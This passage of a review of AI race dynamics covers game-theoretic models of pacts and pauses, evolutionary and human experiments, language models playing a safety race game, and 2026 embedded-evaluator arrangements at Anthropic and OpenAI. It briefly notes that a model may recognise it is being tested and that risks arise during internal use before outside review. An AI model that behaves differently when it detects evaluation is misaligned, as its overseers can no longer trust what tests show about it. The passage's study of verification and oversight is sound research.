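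Each state compares the pact with an all-out race. In one of the paper's examples, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each discovery that breaks new ground has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The laggard's chances in the table follow from those two numbers.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard accepts the pact? | Leader accepts the pact? |
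|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |

The pact works only if the lead is exactly two discoveries. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. With a lead of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to keep its discoveries to itself. Other parameter values can allow a wider range of leads, but the range has both a lower and an upper limit when a lot depends on reaching transformative AI first and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

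The limits depend on the everyday benefits. When these are small, a large enough lead prevents a race, because the laggard will either drop out on its own or accept a pact. When they are very large, no lead prevents a race, because both states want all the discoveries they can get.

High stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the loser's lasting harm in the example falls from 4 to 1 per period, no pact is possible, whatever the size of the lead. The laggard would accept one however far behind it was, but the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to give anything away.

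In the example, the pact would nearly halve the expected number of accidents, because one state would do research for 25 periods instead of two states for about 24. The pact would delay transformative AI by only about one period. The model has no safety spending, so we cannot tell from it whether the leader would be more careful without competition. The laggard would also have to accept certain defeat in the main contest, and a state that expected to be dominated might refuse.

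The pact can hold without perfect monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. It still prefers to keep the pact in some cases, for instance when transformative AI is probably a long way off. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over technology one piece at a time on a fixed schedule. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, it runs out of technology to share, and the pact can collapse because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

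Treaty proposals for AI already include similar incentives. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several and suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states behind the frontier. Under some of the proposals, members would also restrict trade in AI products with states that did not meet the agreed standards.

### How quickly a lead can disappear

Sharing could also undermine an agreement to pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes longer than six months to catch up. When u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, and that research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is the original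 lead multiplied by

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

During a joint pause, the leader has a limited time to discover and respond to a secret advance. That time shrinks even if both sides comply, because computing power keeps growing and a cheater could use it. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The monitoring that each country would be willing to pay for deters cheating only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, so the agreement can last about 19 months.

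If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the countries could not sustain the pause even at the start. Help with capabilities therefore weakens this kind of agreement. But joint safety research strengthens it. If both countries commit to the same research programme and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 19, because cooperation is worth more to them and breaking away is less tempting.

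Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the number of months is not a literal estimate. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. With the same inputs, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the final milestone first.

### Which safety work rivals could share

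The models assume that a state can share safety methods and capabilities separately. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this is true. It identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

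They judge that verification methods and shared protocols carry less of this risk than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run does not make anyone's AI better. Its main dangers are that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and that a partner could build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the method in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make such a loophole harder to hide. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know, although states may try to bend them to their own advantage.

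Infrastructure is harder to share safely because a computing cluster built for safety research could also train dangerous systems. Evaluations are also difficult to share safely because testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out how dangerous it could be, and the techniques for doing this can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" was useful in testing, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. Tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may also require secret information.

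These are expert judgements about risks, not measurements, and the paper does not weigh them against the benefits. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters altogether and cooperate on risk management and incident reporting.

Both papers cite as a precedent the United States' decision in the early 1960s to give the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more capable.

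### Safety methods, capabilities and news of progress

Sharing safety methods, sharing capabilities and disclosing progress have different effects in these models. The table uses the earlier example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, to show how the overall risk depends on what the leader shares.

| What the leader shares | Risk, e = 0.5 | Risk, e = 0.9 |
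|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 41% |
| News of its progress | 6.7% | 41% |
| A method that cuts the danger of each state's most advanced version from 11% to 4% | 19% | 19% |
| All its knowledge, so that the laggard catches up | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Both the method and its knowledge | 16% | 16% |

News of progress has no effect here because the states already know each other's levels. If they did not, the news could help or harm, as in the one-shot races. In *The IAEA Solution*, a state most needs to learn whether its rival is keeping the pact.

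The safety method alone makes the moderate rivals less safe and the bitter ones safer. Sharing knowledge hardly affects the moderate rivals and removes most of the danger between the bitter ones. But combining the safety method with shared knowledge makes both pairs less safe than sharing knowledge alone, because they switch to the powerful version.

"Knowledge" in this model includes knowing how to build a more powerful version and knowing how to run the basic version safely. When the bitter laggard catches up, almost all of the improvement comes from knowing how to run the basic version safely, since neither state then deploys the powerful one. A leader that could teach its rival to run the basic version safely, without teaching it to build the powerful one, might get most of the benefit while giving away much less. Permissive action links came close to this for nuclear weapons, but it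 is much less clear which AI safety methods would.

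## How people, populations and AI models behave in simulated races

In the models so far, developers calculate their best replies to each other. Some researchers have instead simulated races in which players copy whoever is doing well, and others have watched people and language models play.

### Copying what works

In evolutionary game theory, which began as a way to study animal behaviour, players imitate each other instead of calculating the best strategy. Each player in a population follows a fixed strategy and earns an average payoff against the others. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with another player's and may switch to that player's strategy. The chance of switching is 50 per cent if the two payoffs are equal, and rises the further the other player is ahead. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The aim is to find which strategies the population uses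 most of the time.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to AI races between teams drawn from a population of 100. A safe team advances one step per round at a cost of 1, while an unsafe team advances s steps, usually 1.5, at no cost. In each round the teams share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete W steps wins a prize of 10,000. A team that is always unsafe runs a given risk of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. An inspector may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round.

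A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditional. A conditional team starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

### When unsafe play spreads

If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market hardly matters. The table shows one team's average share of the prize per round, allowing for disasters.

| Risk of disaster if always unsafe | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
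|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 105 | 52.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

With a risk of 60 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two safe teams would each earn more than two unsafe ones, but an unsafe team always earns more than a safe team it meets, so others copy it and unsafe play takes over. With a risk of 80 per cent, the game is a stag hunt. If half the population is safe, a safe team earns 25 on average and an unsafe one 22.5, so safe play spreads.

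Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent when s is 1.5. But safety is more likely than unsafe behaviour to take over only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, imitation leads the teams to an outcome that is worse for all of them.

The conditional strategy doesn't narrow this range. By the time a conditional team sees that its rival is unsafe, the rival is already ahead, and copying it only stops the gap from growing. Adding teams widens the range. With five, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, and that team wins.

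Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the unsafe team's rival. In a short race, this left both limits unchanged, because a safe team that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. This corresponds to maximum enmity in the 2013 model.

### When caution is costly

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff. By that measure, forcing every team to be safe lowers welfare when the risk is below 33 per cent. At 30 per cent, two unsafe teams each earn 52.5 per round, while two safe teams each earn 50, because the unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time. Above 78 per cent, regulation is unnecessary because safe behaviour spreads without it.

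This account counts only the teams' own earnings, so it is reasonable for a risky product that might ruin its maker but a poor guide to disasters that harm everybody. If a disaster also caused the rest of society losses worth ten times the prize, it would be better for every team to act safely once the risk passed 3 per cent, instead of 33 per cent.

Very long races produce the opposite problem, too much caution. If a race takes a million steps, the prize adds almost nothing per round, so nearly all of the teams' income comes from the market. Two safe teams then earn 1 each per round, while two unsafe ones earn 2 each before losses from disasters. Without inspections, teams therefore earn more when all of them are unsafe than when all are safe, as long as the risk of disaster is below 50 per cent. But the model predicts that conditional teams will displace unsafe ones once the risk passes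 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 25 and 50 per cent.

The 25 per cent figure depends on a questionable payoff. The paper describes a team's risk of disaster as proportional to its share of unsafe rounds. A conditional team that meets an unsafe one plays unsafe in every round after the first, yet the payoffs give it no risk. If it bore that risk, conditional teams would displace unsafe ones only when the risk of disaster was above 50 per cent, and without inspections the range of excessive caution would disappear. With inspections, some of that range would remain. If an unsafe team has a 30 per cent chance of being caught in each round, safe teams spread once the risk passes about 34 per cent, although teams would earn more from unsafe play up to 45 per cent.

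### Unequal connections

In that model, every team is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead models about a thousand teams on networks, where each team competes with and copies only its neighbours.

A regular grid, in which every team has four neighbours, changed almost nothing. But in networks where a few hubs have many connections and most teams have few, unsafe play in short races became much less common in the range where it had taken over before. This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub. An unsafe hub is soon surrounded by unsafe rivals and earns less, while a safe hub gains when its neighbours copy its safe play.

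When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected teams always act safely, many other teams began to do the same. In long races, fixing the behaviour of only the most connected team was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where taking risks would have brought higher payoffs. This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential developers.

The effect depends on hubs earning more simply because they have more connections. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, the networks behaved much like the regular grid. The leading AI developers are also probably closer to the original model than to a network of a thousand teams, because there are only a handful of them and most compete directly with all the others.

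### People in a race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

Each participant represented a company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

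Players earned few points from the rounds themselves. In each round, they earned 1 point each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

A winner who had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had been unsafe in every round. A winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The table shows expected earnings in points for players who never change their choice, and how often people in each group were unsafe after the first round.

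| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no difference, although two unsafe players could expect to earn four times as much at 60 per cent as at 90. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they acted unsafely in the race. The results did not support that prediction either.

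Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. Its players were unsafe more often, and the difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

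Players who calculated their best strategy would not always play safe either. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who plays unsafe once and then stays safe wins by half a step and runs very little risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, this strategy earns about 97 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. An evolutionary model with strong imitation predicts almost universal unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, and almost none when it is 90 per cent. To match what people did, Domingos and Han had to assume much weaker imitation and frequent random changes of strategy.

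### Copying and falling behind

After finding no support for their main predictions, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices. These exploratory analyses can suggest what to test next, but searching through many possible patterns is likely to turn up some by chance.

The strongest pattern was that people tended to match their rival's last move. An unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that a player would be unsafe in the next round. Some of this may not be copying, since some pairs may be more reckless than others. When the analysis allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect on a player who had just been safe was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

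The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Players usually get ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. That could hide a real effect of falling behind, but the experiment cannot separate such an effect from players' initial willingness to take risks.

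The experiment also has no group that developed the technology without a rival. Some participants might have chosen the faster and better-paid option anyway, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

Unlike the shared disasters in most race models, the setback falls only on the winner. A reckless player who loses the race avoids it, and no player's recklessness endangers anyone else. The experiment therefore leaves out the main reason to expect too little safety, which is that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. If others shared the harm, people might take more risks, or they might be more careful to avoid hurting anyone.

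### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Most were the smaller, cheaper versions. Each model played against copies of itself, which produced 60 records of play per model to compare with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
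|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in progress, but weakly |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

People varied much more than any one model did. Some people were nearly always safe and others nearly always unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play, people showed every pattern, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

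Players with similar averages can also behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was almost no help in predicting the model's next one. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its average unsafe rate of 33 per cent implies that it was also nearly always safe at 60 per cent. Two players who never change their choice would earn the most by choosing this way. Players may find this easier to achieve against a copy of themselves than against a stranger.

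Pham and colleagues varied the models' instructions, describing the company's executive as anything from cautious to fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had barely predicted how they played. If a company let an AI system make such decisions, the wording of the system's instructions could affect its choices more than the danger itself.

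Two of the OpenAI models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. These results give little support to the idea that races become steadily less safe as companies are added, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each move for the current round, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game much better, but their choices alone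 cannot prove it.

### Role-playing exercises

These simple games leave out negotiation, spying and governments, but *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, includes all three. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

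The participants formed teams representing the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. On each turn, a team chose two political or business actions and decided how to use its AI researchers. It could keep these decisions secret. If a team finished a radically transformative AI system, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe.

Companies usually told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. When a team was about to deploy a transformative system, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, even though many of the participants knew a lot about AI risk. But they were playing a game with victory conditions, near the end of a session, and a bad dice roll would hurt nobody.

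Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare. When teams reached one, facilitators sometimes asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. The facilitators made cheating harder if the teams had put more work into verification. The best results came when governments recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Companies rarely managed to cooperate unless a government took them over or brought them into a partnership.

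These are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also decided whether many of the players' actions succeeded, and the rules made AI advance quickly unless governments stepped in. The exercises are therefore useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but they can't show how likely each failure is.

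### What happens if players cannot see each other

In Domingos and Han's experiment, players always saw their rival's position and last move, so the results cannot show whether hiding either one would make people safer.

Hiding moves could raise or lower the risk. Players seem to become less safe after seeing a rival's unsafe move and safer after seeing a safe one. Across all the groups, players were unsafe 58 per cent of the time. If this matching pattern is entirely real, they were unsafe roughly 67 per cent of the time after a rival's unsafe move and 46 per cent after a safe one. Players who could not see the last move would have to guess it, so hiding moves would make the race more dangerous if they assumed the move was unsafe and safer if they assumed it was safe.

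The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. Every player was equally capable, so a rival's position depended only on the choices both had made so far. This differs from the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues predicted that close rivals would cut safety. To test their prediction, researchers could give some players faster steps, then show the difference to some pairs and hide it from others.

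There is only limited support for Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms will hold back if they can see each other do so. Participants learned of every move immediately, and many seem to have matched their rivals' moves, yet they were unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that retaliation did not always erase a lead. A player who was unsafe in every round stayed half a step ahead of a rival who started safe and then copied every move, and that was enough to win the whole prize. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also have a stronger reason to stop together, because each is in danger for as long as the other continues.

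Teams in the role-playing exercises could choose what to reveal, but neither openness nor secrecy prevented a race. The companies almost always tried to get ahead of each other when all research was public, and rivals tried to steal any research that was kept secret. In quite a few games, a team or alliance that discovered it was about to lose launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing.

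## What present AI agreements and inspections reveal to rivals

Teams in the role-playing exercises could either publish their research or hide it. Real developers have started to take a middle course by letting outsiders look inside the company and report part of what they see. Some have also published training records and signed safety commitments, and their leaders have called for everyone to slow down together.

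These arrangements are mainly meant to reassure governments and the public, but competitors learn from them too. The table sorts them by what a rival learns. The entries are inferences from the published terms, since neither the companies nor the governments describe them this way.

| Arrangement | What a rival learns | Does it notice a speed-up sooner? | Does it learn who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
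| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Mostly conduct | Yes, but with a lag of months | Only roughly |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Depends on what each may examine | Possibly | Probably not |
| OpenAI's pretraining record | Capability, and its growth over time | Yes, if OpenAI keeps publishing | Partly |
| White House Accord | Very little | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Mostly news of accidents | Hardly | No |

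None of them is meant to give a rival usable technology.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore see this information and publish their conclusions about the risks.

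Anthropic's earlier terms for METR were much stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it, but did neither. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto under the October terms. It can still redact information that is not public, but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether any findings depend heavily on the missing material.

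The first major result under these terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

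Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A rival that reads the published version learns that Anthropic has accelerated, but learns much less about how. This is fairly close to an inspection that shows rivals what a developer is doing without revealing its technology.

Outside review also let rivals learn of Anthropic's research speed-up slightly sooner. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher overall figure plausible. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its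 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rivals got the clearer account about three months after the vaguer one, and about a year after the speed-up seems to have begun.

Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's word for the result. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

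In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's assurances are not good enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

The last objection matters less to a rival than to a regulator. If Anthropic expelled the evaluators, its competitors would probably hear about it and could treat the expulsion as a warning. The doubts about independence are more serious, since a company that slowed down on METR's assurance would be risking its business on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of the models. But Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm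 Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such evaluations existed yet.

### OpenAI's assessors and its pretraining record

After Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of Altman's pledge.

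The limits on scope matter to a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI is racing, because an assessor who may examine only one project can report that it found no problems there but can't rule out faster work elsewhere in the company. Any delay in publication also adds to the time a rival takes to detect racing.

Apollo Research, one of the four, had already explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outsiders need to see more than finished products. It notes that outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, while some of the worst dangers may arise much earlier, when the company is using the model internally. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Rivals who see only released models also miss this earlier period, so a company can build a lead in private for months. In *Cooperating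 Against Catastrophe*, such a hidden period makes cheating worthwhile.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen before, in this case the company's own code. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures a model's prediction errors, so lower is better. Mowshowitz called the release "an excellent sign".

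This is capability information directly from the developer. Because the record covers several years, it also contains information about conduct. METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The record is probably better evidence of OpenAI's speed than of its rank. Competitors don't have OpenAI's private code, so they can't run the same test on their own models and compare the results. But they may well conclude that OpenAI is pulling ahead, and in the one-shot models such news can make a close race more dangerous. One voluntary release also doesn't commit OpenAI to publish the next year's figures, which a rival might want in order to check whether OpenAI had kept a promise to slow down.

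### Could an inspector certify conduct alone?

In principle, an inspector could tell rivals whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing the developer's capabilities. METR's experience suggests that this would be difficult if the agreement limited how fast capabilities could grow.

Suppose companies had agreed to improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the historical rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, based on a combined index of test scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reported. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. So after eleven weeks with internal data, an inspector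 still couldn't have said with much confidence whether Anthropic had broken such an agreement.

A limit on inputs, such as a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, should be easier to check. METR has already seen training data of this kind at Anthropic, and an inspector could report whether a company had passed without revealing the figures. The main weakness is that some experiments serve both safety and capability, so a company could relabel capability work as safety work.

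It would also help if one inspector could see several rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, in an exercise designed to be repeated at intervals rather than for each new model. An inspector with good access to all four companies could tell each of them that the other three were complying, without revealing who was ahead. Nobody has given METR this job, and any inspector doing it would have to protect the four competitors' secrets extremely well.

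### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. By late September, Fudenberg and Koh put the number above 1,300.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic then called for a slowdown himself, and the heads of other leading companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect the profits of established firms. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His plan therefore uses them partly to provide conduct information, although METR's first big assessment measured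 how fast Anthropic was moving, not whether it was keeping to any limit.

In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". One is what White calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

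If a company had to wait before using a new model for research, an evaluator with access to its internal tools could check whether anyone was doing so early. The evaluator would not have to publish the model's test scores, but rivals would learn from the start of the waiting period that the company had a much stronger model. Companies could avoid most of this disclosure by notifying only the evaluators, who would then report only violations.

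The evaluators would have to work faster than METR did in the autumn. METR published its assessment 85 days after starting work, so a check that took as long would finish at about the same time as the waiting period. Checking usage records through continuous access would probably be much faster than a research project with interviews.

### Why labs race in Gan's model

Whether any of this would slow development depends on why companies are going so fast. Gan tries to measure the reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model has three equal labs and covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of disaster. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

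Each lab has to decide how much a month of delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. Gan calls this amount the lab's "hurdle" and measures it in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the period.

A month of delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent. Of this, 0.25 per cent is lost because the payoff arrives later, and 2.5 per cent because rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it will accept the delay only if doing so removes three times as much danger, about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, a delay would not change anyone's chance of winning, and removing 0.25 points would be enough.

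| Part of each lab's hurdle | Points per month of delay |
|---|---|
| Discounting (payoffs come later) | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard (rivals bear most of the danger) | 0.50 |
| Contest (rivals may win the prize) | 7.5 |

This split attributes almost everything to the contest because it counts a joint effect as the contest's alone. Two-thirds of the contest's 7.5 points arise only because each lab ignores most of the danger. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each force separately. The length of the third case follows from the model's formula.

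| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first achieves 91 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, while removing it second achieves only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent.

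These figures do not show how strongly real companies care about winning. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest just high enough to produce that result. That strength would therefore include any other motive for speed, such as a belief that the danger is small.

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 points, about 1 of which comes from the contest. The contest's average share of the reduction in risk falls to 44 per cent, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the shared hazard alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues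 that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

As a rough estimate from the model, a mandatory wait that delayed all three labs by three months in total would lower the risk from 75 to about 68 per cent, assuming that each month removed 8.3 points. A wait before every new generation of models could add up to much more. Gan finds that a common rule which may delay the end of takeoff by up to a year reduces the risk to 47 per cent.

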